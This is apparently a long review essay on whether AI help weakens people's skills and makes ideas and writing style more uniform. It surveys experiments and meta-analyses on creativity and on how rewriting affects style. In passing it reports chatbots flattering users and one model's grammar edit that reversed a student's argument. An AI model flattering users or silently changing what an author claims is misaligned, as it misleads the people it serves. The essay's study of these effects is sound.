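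To tell a weak incentive from a lost ability, researchers could randomly assign people to use AI or not for a year, then pay them all well for good work done without it. If the pay brought the AI group level with the others, its members had only lacked a reason to try. If a gap remained, they had lost some skill or failed to acquire it.

In the podcast, Gilbert advises people to build foundational abilities first and offload afterwards. An adult who learned to write essays before 2022 has already built those abilities. A child who has had a chatbot since primary school may not have, so his scepticism is more reassuring about adults than about children.

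*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) offers one possible argument of the kind Gilbert asks for. Notebooks and calculators took over storage and arithmetic but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can also do the composing and adapts to its user. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with limited support, and notes that studies of earlier tools such as calculators mostly did not find the decline people feared.

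### Tools as parts of the mind

Gilbert and his critics both ask what people can do without the tool, but some philosophers question whether that is the right test. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing a button to rotate it on screen takes about a third as long. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape will fit, not just to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers argue that the button press is then part of the player's thinking. They say a process that would count as thinking inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

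Clark and Chalmers extend this argument from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to visit a museum, recalls that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries, and goes there too. They hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. Plato's Thamus assumed the opposite when he called written marks "external characters which are no part of themselves", in Harold Fowler's 1914 translation of *Phaedrus*.

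If a chatbot can play the same role as Otto's notebook, then testing a user without the chatbot is like testing Otto without the notebook, and a low score doesn't show that the user has become less capable. But chatbots share only some of the four features that make Otto's case convincing.

| Feature of Otto's case | A chatbot |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant | True of some heavy users |
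| He can get the information without difficulty | Usually true, as long as the company keeps the service running |
| He automatically accepts what he finds | True of some users, but often unwise |
| The information is there because he accepted it in the past | Mostly false, since the answers are new to the user |

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth feature was necessary. The third causes the most trouble. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out, Otto doesn't check his notebook for errors, but chatbot users often should check the answers they get. In a 2023 experiment that the paper cites, radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Someone who uses a chatbot carefully is therefore consulting it as they would an adviser. Trusting it as Otto trusts his notebook comes closer to having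 an extended mind, but it also means taking in the chatbot's mistakes as one's own beliefs.

Clark and Chalmers imagined a twin of Otto whose notebook gives the wrong street. The twin has a false belief, not just a faulty notebook, and walks to the wrong place. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) draws on the same tradition to argue that a person and a chatbot can build delusions together.

Clark no longer considers the notebook a close comparison. He told Pillay that a chatbot is "not quite a person, but it certainly isn't a notebook", and that the nearest comparisons are a long-term couple, a think tank or a sports team. He distinguishes delegating to AI from cooperating with it, where, at its best, a person's questions improve the answers and the answers lead to better questions. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, likewise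 place work with generative AI between a person's own intended creation and an extension of their mind.

According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argued in a 2025 article that generative AI can in principle be part of a person's extended mind, provided the person practises "extended cognitive hygiene". This means judging what mental work to let a system do, as one would judge which ideas to accept. The advice is sensible, but following it requires the kind of judgment that critics fear people will lose.

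Otto's case also differs from most chatbot use in two ways that favour the critics. His notebook replaces a memory he has already lost, while a healthy student's chatbot often replaces something the student could still do or learn. And Otto wrote the notebook himself, whereas a company owns the chatbot and can change how it behaves overnight. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On that view, users have a strong complaint if a company withdraws a tool they think with, and an equally strong one if it makes the tool flatter them. So sycophancy is a greater threat to authenticity if the chatbot is part of the user's mind than if the chatbot is only a tool.

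### Large models as a cultural technology

Clark is concerned with one person and their tools, whereas Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) look at whole societies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They think large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use what other people know, and that it is a mistake to picture the models as minds.

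Prices, government categories and large AI models all work by leaving things out. The price of bread reflects harvests, wages and fuel costs in a single number, so a shopper can act on it without knowing anything about farming. A government category such as "unemployed" hides large differences between people, but lets an office pay benefits to millions of them. A large model condenses an enormous body of writing and pictures, and makes new operations possible, such as turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants.

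This argument is a good answer to anyone who objects to AI simply because it reuses old patterns. People have always learned from patterns that others left behind, and a summary that drops detail can let its readers do more. The argument is weaker against the claim that AI makes people more alike, because Farrell and colleagues concede much of it. They write that earlier cultural technologies provoked "justified concerns" about homogenization, misinformation and shifts in power. Their examples include central banks that watched a few economic variables and gave little attention to the housing market before the 2008 financial crisis.

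They also think that large models do best in situations that were common in their training data and worst in rare or new ones. This could worsen the homogenization that the sociologist Max Weber feared from bureaucracy. But they note that John Stuart Mill expected markets to have the opposite effect, by bringing people into contact with other ways of life. Large models might have that effect too, for instance if developers chose to build systems in which models with different perspectives debated one another, though a single helpful assistant doesn't do this by default.

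Farrell and colleagues also concede that the safeguards that helped societies cope in the past took long efforts to build. Print eventually had editors, peer review and libel laws, and financial markets had deposit insurance and regulators. People inside and outside those industries worked to create these safeguards, and many of them must have been worried. That societies lived with print is therefore poor evidence that the worry was unnecessary, since the worry may have been part of the reason things turned out tolerably.

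Two of the four, Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, repeat in *AI as Social Technology* that seeing large models as future self-motivated agents is a category error. Developers now build models into systems that carry out long tasks on their own, so the comparison with a library catalogue is less complete than it was. The cultural argument doesn't depend on that comparison, since a system that plans someone's holiday still draws on what other travellers wrote. Critics such as Sherry Turkle have a different worry, about what conversations with chatbots do to friendship. Classing chatbots with prices doesn't answer it, because prices don't comfort people or tell them that their plans are brilliant.

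### What people gain

Many people who get help from a chatbot would otherwise get none. A migrant who speaks little of the local language can use one to write to a landlord about a broken boiler, and a man who could never draw can use one to make a picture for his daughter's birthday. New options like these add to a person's autonomy by Raz's test.

Studies of work partly support this view. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* brings together several experiments in which the least experienced people gained most. AI raised the productivity of novice customer-support agents by roughly 30% or more, and it helped weaker writers improve most. Across 4,867 software developers, it increased completed tasks by 26%, with the largest effects among junior staff. Experts gained less and sometimes did worse. In one trial, 16 highly experienced developers took 19% longer when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools.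 All of these systems are now outdated, so the effect sizes may have changed.

Anthropic's analysis of more than 80,000 responses about AI use, which Pillay describes, also suggests that the balance between benefits and worries differs between groups. Students, teachers and academics were especially likely both to report learning benefits and to worry about losing mental abilities. Tradespeople often reported learning benefits too, but hardly ever reported that worry. Perhaps they use AI mainly to learn things outside their trade, and keep practising the trade by hand. These are people's own impressions, and people may not notice that they are losing a skill.

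Critics can reply that doing more with help is different from being able to do more on one's own. The migrant who writes through a chatbot has less reason to learn the language, which would help them make friends and find work as well as get a boiler fixed. But the chatbot could also teach them the language, so the outcome depends on how they use it. The workplace experiments also don't show that anyone's life became more varied, because they measured how much people produced and how well, not whether they went on to try new things.

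AI can also bring more people into an activity and still cause homogenization. Suppose six of the ten residents of a street write to the council about traffic, each raising a different point. With a chatbot, all ten write, but their letters contain only four different points between them. The chatbot has helped if the council is counting objections, but it has probably made things worse if the council is looking for solutions.

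The argument that AI widens experience is most convincing where people would otherwise have done nothing. It is weaker where a chatbot replaces their own effort or a neighbour who would gladly have helped, and the same person can be in both situations on the same day.

### Delegation as a choice

People may prefer not to do a task even when they could do it themselves. Giving up a choice can be an exercise of autonomy, as Gerald Dworkin illustrated with Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas. Odysseus temporarily gives up his freedom because he has thought about what he will want when he hears the Sirens, and rejects it. Having a chatbot do one's expenses in order to spend the evening with one's children is a more ordinary case, and a critic who objects to it has to explain why doing the expenses would have been a better use of the time.

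Outsiders may also be poor judges of such choices. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that users are often best placed to say whether a system extends their thinking or has made them dependent. Institutions that restrict the tools people think with should therefore justify doing so, even if those tools only support the mind rather than form part of it. This applies both to a university that bans chatbots and to a company that abruptly changes one. Users can still be wrong, since a dependent user may have good reasons to deny the dependence, even to themselves.

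Whether AI use narrows autonomy depends largely on what people delegate. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* distinguishes two things that people often call judgment, deciding what one wants and checking whether a piece of work is good. Someone can hand over nearly all the work and still decide what it is for. Steven Shaw, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pillay that he delegates to AI "all the time" but tries to think first. He contrasts this with "cognitive surrender", in which people accept the output without scrutiny and are "just following". He considers AI appropriate for structured tasks such as coding, but thinks some questions have no right answer and that people can only settle these for themselves.

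The effect of AI can also depend on whether people think a problem through before using it. Pillay describes research from the universities of Chicago and Toronto in which participants analysed documents and wrote a critical argument. Having AI from the start improved their performance when time was too short, but worsened it when they had enough time, partly because they settled on the model's framing too soon. Those who thought the problem through first had their own view to compare with the model's, and they gave broader answers and engaged more with opposing views.

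Critics can accept that delegation is sometimes autonomous and still doubt that people are well informed when they choose it. Gilbert and the psychologist Evan Risko found in a 2016 review that people often decide to offload because of mistaken beliefs about their own abilities. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. The 16 developers who worked more slowly with it thought it had made them 20% faster.

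Many small choices can also add up to an outcome nobody chose. Pillay retells a 2012 internet fable about a magic earring whose advice is always better than the wearer's own ideas. Wearers live unusually happy lives, but after their deaths the parts of their brains responsible for higher decision-making turn out to have withered. They had an excellent reason to take the advice each time, but they never faced the larger choice of whether to stop making decisions, and after enough years they might no longer have been able to make that choice well.

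A person who delegates autonomously should be able to take the task back, or at least have accepted that they won't. Someone who plans meals with a chatbot could apply Elster's test by planning alone for a month, to see whether they had handed over only the planning or had also lost track of what they like to eat.

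## Whether AI help makes creative work more alike

People who get ideas from a chatbot tend to produce stories and proposals that resemble one another somewhat more than those of people working without one. Most experiments have found this effect, but estimates of its size range from small to large, and in some experiments AI left variety unchanged or increased it. These studies mainly concern content, such as plots and ideas, rather than style and vocabulary.

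### How researchers measure similarity

Researchers can count how many different films a group watches, but hardly any two stories are identical, so they need a measure of partial likeness. They usually run each text through an embedding model, a program that turns text into a long list of numbers and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The program that Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, used produces 384 numbers for each text. One can picture each list as an arrow from a common starting point. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

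cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Suppose an embedding model represented each text as two numbers, which we can draw as an arrow of length 1. "Time is a river" gets (1, 0), "Time is a stream that never turns back" gets (0.96, 0.28), and "Time is a thief" gets (0.6, 0.8).

| Pair | Calculation | Similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| River and stream | 1 × 0.96 + 0 × 0.28 | 0.96 | 16° |
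| Stream and thief | 0.96 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.8 | 0.80 | 37° |
| River and thief | 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 | 0.60 | 53° |
| Average of the three pairs | | 0.79 | |

Some researchers subtract the similarity from 1 and report a distance, which here would average 0.21.

Two of these three metaphors share an idea, but three metaphors with three different ideas could also average 0.79 if each pair were moderately similar. The score also rises when texts merely share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that chatbot answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief, had a median of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas.

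A similarity of 0.7 may therefore mean only that two texts answer the same question. The score is most informative when researchers give two groups the same task and compare them. Even then, it doesn't measure quality or whether a reader would care about the difference between two texts.

### Why a chatbot repeats itself

Training on people's ratings is one likely cause of repetitive answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative, which they call typicality bias. They write the score that an answer y to a prompt x receives in training as

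r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to this answer before developers tuned it on ratings. It serves as a measure of how typical the answer is. The number α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and ε is noise.

Developers train the model to earn high scores, but with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best strategy for the model is to give each answer a probability proportional to

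π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative shares. If α is 0, γ is 1 and the mix stays the same. If α equals β, γ is 2 and training squares the probabilities. In the earlier example of condolence letters, squaring raised the share of the most common opening phrase from 60% to 78%. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, γ would be 6 and the same phrase would open 98% of letters.

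*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is above zero using HelpSteer, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for correctness and helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model's probabilities were used to measure typicality. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and typical wording may be easier to follow, so α may partly reflect a real advantage. The training would still narrow the model's answers even if the raters were right to prefer typical wording.

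*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also traces the problem to this later stage of training. In its tests, models had to choose among options that should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option. On some prompts, models favoured one option so strongly that no permitted "temperature", a setting that adds randomness, could have evened out the choices. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that when Wenger and Kenett tried making models' answers more random, they got nonsensical sentences.

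Zhang and colleagues asked a model for a joke about coffee five times and got the same joke each time. They propose asking instead for several answers at once, along with their probabilities. A request for one joke brings out the most typical one, while a request for several brings out different jokes because a typical list is varied. They tested this method on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The diversity score in the table is 1 minus the average similarity between answers, as a percentage.

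| | One answer per request | Several answers per request | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

For jokes, most of the gain comes from asking for several at once. Human raters agreed, scoring the variety of the jokes at 1.83 out of 4 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, they scored plain lists at 2.76, barely above the 2.74 for single requests, and lists with probabilities at 3.06. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the possible answers, and sometimes worked less well. Someone who asks for a list and always takes the first item may gain little from either method.

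### How much different chatbots resemble one another

If each chatbot repeated its own ideas but those ideas differed between chatbots, people could restore variety by using different chatbots. Wenger and Kenett tested whether chatbots differ in this way by giving 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. One asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork, another for a chain of words in which each brings the next to mind, and the third for ten words as unrelated as possible. The main comparison used seven models, each from a different developer, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.

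| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.46 | 0.74 | 2.2 |
| Word chain | 0.53 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| Unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.4 |

Researchers conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large, so these gaps are very large. Yet the models did about as well as people on individual originality, slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third. A person who sees one chatbot's list of uses for a fork could reasonably find it inventive without knowing that other chatbots would give much the same list.

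Some of the gap comes from the form of the answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word answers in the unusual-uses test, the effect size fell from 2.2 to 1.1, which is still large. Using models from different developers added hardly any variety. The average distance between answers was 0.445 for those models, compared with 0.441 for five models from Meta's Llama family. Instructions helped a little more. Telling the models to be bold, and promising them $200 for the highest creativity score, raised the distance from 0.46 to 0.58. Even telling them to be bland and soulless raised it to 0.49.

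These tests are short and artificial, and the models they used are all outdated now. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model and reported in detail on 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases in advertisements for iPhone cases.

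For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any sensible answers to the same request, from people or machines, would be far more alike than that. They found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also passed the 0.8 mark. Among Jiang and colleagues' pairs, 61% passed it, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The models' answers therefore converged, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. The current version of "Artificial Hivemind" describes that comparison as only a reference for the scale.

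The two groups also disagree about the best-known example. In the original study, models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to give two kinds of answer, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label the comparison in each of 2,150 answers from 43 of that study's models. Rivers appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, alongside many rarer comparisons. In answers from 15 more recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, rivers appeared in 81%. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example probably exaggerates the general problem.

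The models look no more varied with one dominant answer than with two. The difference matters mainly for how to increase variety, because the rarer metaphors show that models can already produce alternatives. It is also uncertain whether people would give more varied answers, since the river is an ancient metaphor for time and neither research group has a comparable set of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers but suspected that AI had written most of them.

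Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people. They also found that the people's answers were broadly as varied as those given in person before chatbots were common. Their results are therefore better evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's, at least on short tests. The size of the gap is still unknown for everyday requests such as mottos and advertisements.

The models probably resemble each other for several reasons. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to overlapping collections of web text and similar training methods. Jiang and colleagues add that some models may have learned from text that other models wrote. They did not test these explanations, and companies keep much of their training data secret.

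### What happens when people use the ideas

A writer can ignore a chatbot's suggestion or turn it into something else, so similar suggestions need not lead to similar stories. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people, who each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

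Readers preferred the stories by writers who could get AI ideas. When writers could get up to five ideas, readers rated their stories 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (suitability for the audience and potential as a published book) than stories by writers working alone. Almost all of the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. When these writers could get five ideas, readers rated their stories about as highly as those of the writers who had scored highest.

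The AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores among the unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. The averages include writers who declined the AI ideas, so the effect on those who accepted may have been somewhat larger.

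The likely reason is anchoring, in which people stay close to the first idea they see. Doshi and Hauser compared each assisted story with the first AI idea its writer received, and each unassisted story with a random AI idea on the same topic. The assisted stories were about 4 points closer to the AI idea. Another possible reason is that weak stories can differ in faults nobody would miss, such as a confusing plot or an abrupt ending, and correcting these would also make stories more alike.

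Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the AI, but together they produce a narrower range of stories. Someone reading a single story would notice only the improvement, but an editor choosing among thousands of submissions might notice the narrowing, as might a publisher looking for something its rivals don't have.

The experiment used a 2023 model and gave writers a ready-made idea instead of letting them converse with the model. In ordinary use, people can add details from their own lives, reject a plot or ask for something stranger, which could make their stories less alike. They can also let the chatbot write the whole story, which would probably make the stories more alike.

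### Two estimates from many experiments

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, support the first half of Doshi and Hauser's finding, that people individually do better with AI. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found that AI help made people's work more creative, with an effect size of 0.27. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, which covers 44 studies, puts the gain at 0.54 but warns of possible publication bias, the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often.

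Holzner and colleagues estimated a fall in variety of 0.86. A year later, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) gathered a much larger set of experiments in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the combined rise in similarity as 0.33. To compare the two figures, one can convert each to the chance that a randomly chosen AI-assisted work is closer to the rest of its group than a randomly chosen unassisted work is to the rest of its own. This chance would be 50% if AI had no effect. The conversion assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width.

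| | Holzner and colleagues | de Rooij and Biskjaer |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of variety | 4 | 19 |
| Effect sizes | 6 | 61 |
| Combined effect | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Chance that the AI-assisted work is more typical of its group | 73% | 59% |

The estimates differ partly because Holzner and colleagues had little data. Their estimate of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.40 to 1.33, and it falls to 0.66 when one unusually large result is left out. The lower end of that interval is not far above de Rooij and Biskjaer's figure.

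Holzner and colleagues' result also depends on which four studies they used. One of them, *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compares stories by 60 models with stories by people, so it tests how alike the models are rather than how AI help affects people's writing. In Wenger and Kenett's tests, models differed much less from one another than people did. Two of the others asked for business concepts and research proposals, which are tasks with a defined problem to solve.

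De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest convergence in tasks of this kind. Dolan gives the example of suggesting improvements to public transport, where people may rely more on the chatbot's obvious solutions. The effect was weaker in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. Their collection includes such exercises, along with writing and visual art, so one would expect a lower average. It also includes comparisons of real essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These showed a small fall in variety, but fashions and the people submitting work may also have changed over those years.

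The 0.33 figure is the better estimate of the average effect because it draws on more studies and more kinds of task. It is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular use, which depends on the task and on how people work with the AI.

A few of the studies also gave people a new creative task after they had stopped using AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary. People may still be remembering the suggestions they have just seen, and if so, the effect would fade within days.

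### Scientific topics and Go

Scientific papers are a much larger record of what people choose to work on. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered about a 4.6% smaller range of topics than research that did not.

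The pattern resembles that in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, but the cause is probably different. The papers go back to 1980, and most of the AI in them is software that finds patterns in data, not chatbots that suggest ideas. Such software works best where there is plenty of data, which may draw scientists toward established subjects. The study also can't rule out that scientists in popular, well-funded fields adopted AI sooner. It is reasonable evidence that a tool can narrow a field while helping its users, but weak evidence about chatbots.

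The board game Go offers a contrary case. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, professionals began to study with programs stronger than themselves. Their moves improved, and they more often played moves that no one had played before in the same position. Professionals had long relied on opening patterns that experience seemed to justify, and they learned from the programs that other moves worked.

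A hundred professionals could all adopt the same new opening from the same program, so new moves don't necessarily mean that players vary more. But the study does show that AI can free people from an inherited habit, which is the opposite of what Shannon Vallor expects from systems that reflect the past. Go is unusually well suited to this because the strongest programs learn by playing against themselves instead of by copying people. A Go player can also find out whether an odd move wins, while a novelist has no such test for a chatbot's odd suggestion.

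### Experiments in which AI kept or increased variety

In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) found that AI suggestions can increase variety even in an ordinary creativity test. More than 800 people suggested unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing example ideas. Some saw only examples from earlier participants, and others saw a mixture that included a few or many ideas from GPT-3.5. New answers then became examples for later participants, so the researchers could follow how ideas developed over time.

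When people saw many AI ideas, their answers as a group became more varied, and the variety grew faster. Seeing only a few made no clear difference. Individual answers did not become more creative in either case. Together, these findings are almost the reverse of Doshi and Hauser's.

The comparison groups help explain why. Doshi and Hauser's unassisted writers saw no examples, whereas everyone in this experiment saw some. People can anchor on a stranger's idea as easily as on a chatbot's, and ideas that pass from one person to the next may converge. AI examples could interrupt that process by introducing ideas from outside the group. So a chatbot may make ideas more alike among people who would otherwise think alone, but more varied among people who would otherwise copy one another. Holzner and colleagues included this experiment when comparing the creativity of people and AI, but not when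 estimating variety. Including it might have lowered that estimate.

Variety also depends on whether different people receive different suggestions. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and in another, they told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. The most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas rose slightly, but possibly only by chance, and more answers were hard to classify. In *IDEAFix* (2026), special prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still gave similar solutions, mostly digital or technological ones.

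*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model work in several languages widens the range of its answers, including the cultural knowledge and values they cover. Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes training on many valid answers to the same request, keeping good but rare answers in the training data, and rewarding novelty along with usefulness.

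"Artificial Hivemind" favours making changes to training part of the remedy, because users then don't have to find and set up a fix themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a company can also spare users that work by automatically rewording their requests before they reach the model, which is cheaper than changing training and takes effect at once. But most of the evidence for both approaches concerns what models write, and people offered a more varied list of suggestions might still all choose the most familiar one.

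Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, tested a remedy for the loss of variety that Doshi and Hauser had measured. They adapted the earlier experiment, but took the story ideas from ten AI personas with different cultural backgrounds, styles of thinking and favourite genres. Stories by people who received these ideas were about as varied as stories by people without AI. The researchers had distributed the personas' ideas among the writers, but if users chose for themselves and most picked the same persona, their stories could become more alike again.

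## Whether AI help flattens writing style, dialect and speech

People can keep their own ideas and still come to express them in more similar ways. Chatbots usually reduce the stylistic variety of the texts they rewrite, and some words that ChatGPT uses unusually often have spread into unscripted speech. It is much less clear that whole languages are becoming more uniform, and there is hardly any evidence that shared wording makes people think alike.

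### Writing style before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Three follow writing over time, starting in 2018. They contain 318,490 stories from Reddit, 379,583 articles from the American local news network Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints. The other four pair people's writing with information about the writers.

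The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity, such as how often it repeats words and how far apart grammatically linked words are. They calculated the variance of the scores for each month to see how widely the texts differed.

Suppose five people write letters whose sentences average 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 words. The variance is the average squared distance from the overall average of 20, or (100 + 25 + 0 + 25 + 100) / 5 = 50. If a chatbot edits the letters so that the averages become 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, the variance falls by 36%, to 32. Yet each letter's average has moved only a fifth of the way towards 20, and the highest is still more than twice the lowest. The percentage fall in variance is larger than the change in style because variance uses squared distances. A 21% fall in variance means that texts typically lie 11% closer to the average, and a 50% fall means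 29% closer.

In all three datasets, variance trended more downward after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than before. Only the news articles also showed a clear drop at the time of the release. Variance among the preprints had already been falling for years, and after the release it fell nearly three times as fast.

Without a comparison group, these trends can't rule out other causes. For example, a wave of new authors who learned to write abstracts from the same template would also have reduced the variance. Sourati and colleagues tested whether a rise in AI-written text tended to come before a fall in variety. It did for the preprints and Reddit, but not for the news articles. This is better evidence than the timing of a single event, though newcomers who both use AI and follow templates could produce the same pattern. The Reddit result is also fragile, because the model uses data from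 up to 20 months earlier and there are only 83 months of data.

### What rewriting removes

Sourati and colleagues avoided the problem of changing authors by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The models were given neutral instructions, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21% to 50%, though three of the twelve results they set out in detail fall outside that range. Two of Gemini's rewrites reduced variance by only 16% and 18%, and variance rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. Rewriting therefore tends to flatten style, but how much depends on the model and the request.

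Writing style also gives clues about the writer. The researchers trained computer programs to predict writers' traits from their original texts, including speeches in the US Congress, students' essays and Facebook posts. They then ran the same programs on AI-rewritten versions. The scores in the table combine how often the programs' predictions were right with how many of the cases they found. A perfect score is 1.

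| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing | Share of the advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

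The average loss of about six percentage points is substantial because the programs had not been much better than guessing to begin with. After the texts were rewritten, the programs also more often mistook authors for people who were older, male, Democratic or less empathetic. Part of the loss may come from the test itself, because a program trained only on original texts could miss clues that survive in a different form.

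The evidence on individual words is weaker. More extraverted people used slightly more pronouns in their original essays. This link was no longer statistically significant after rewriting, but the correlation was already small and fell only from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between gender and negative-emotion words weakened more clearly, while neurotic writers still used more of these words than others.

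Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper, warns that AI-assisted writing could make language-based assessments less reliable in mental healthcare and recruitment. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that losing the clues these assessments rely on can also protect people from surveillance and discrimination. A job applicant, for example, may prefer a cover letter that doesn't reveal their age.

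Sourati and colleagues concluded that rewriting changed style but kept the meaning, because 87% of the rewrites scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, disagree. They gave newer models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku) 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, along with an expert's comments on each essay. The students' own revisions had been small and gone in different directions, but the models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, even when told only to correct grammar.

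AI rewriting can keep the subject of a text while changing what its author claims. In one essay, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude-haiku's grammar edit reversed the student's reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps". Such an edit might barely change a similarity score, because the topic and almost all the words stay the same.

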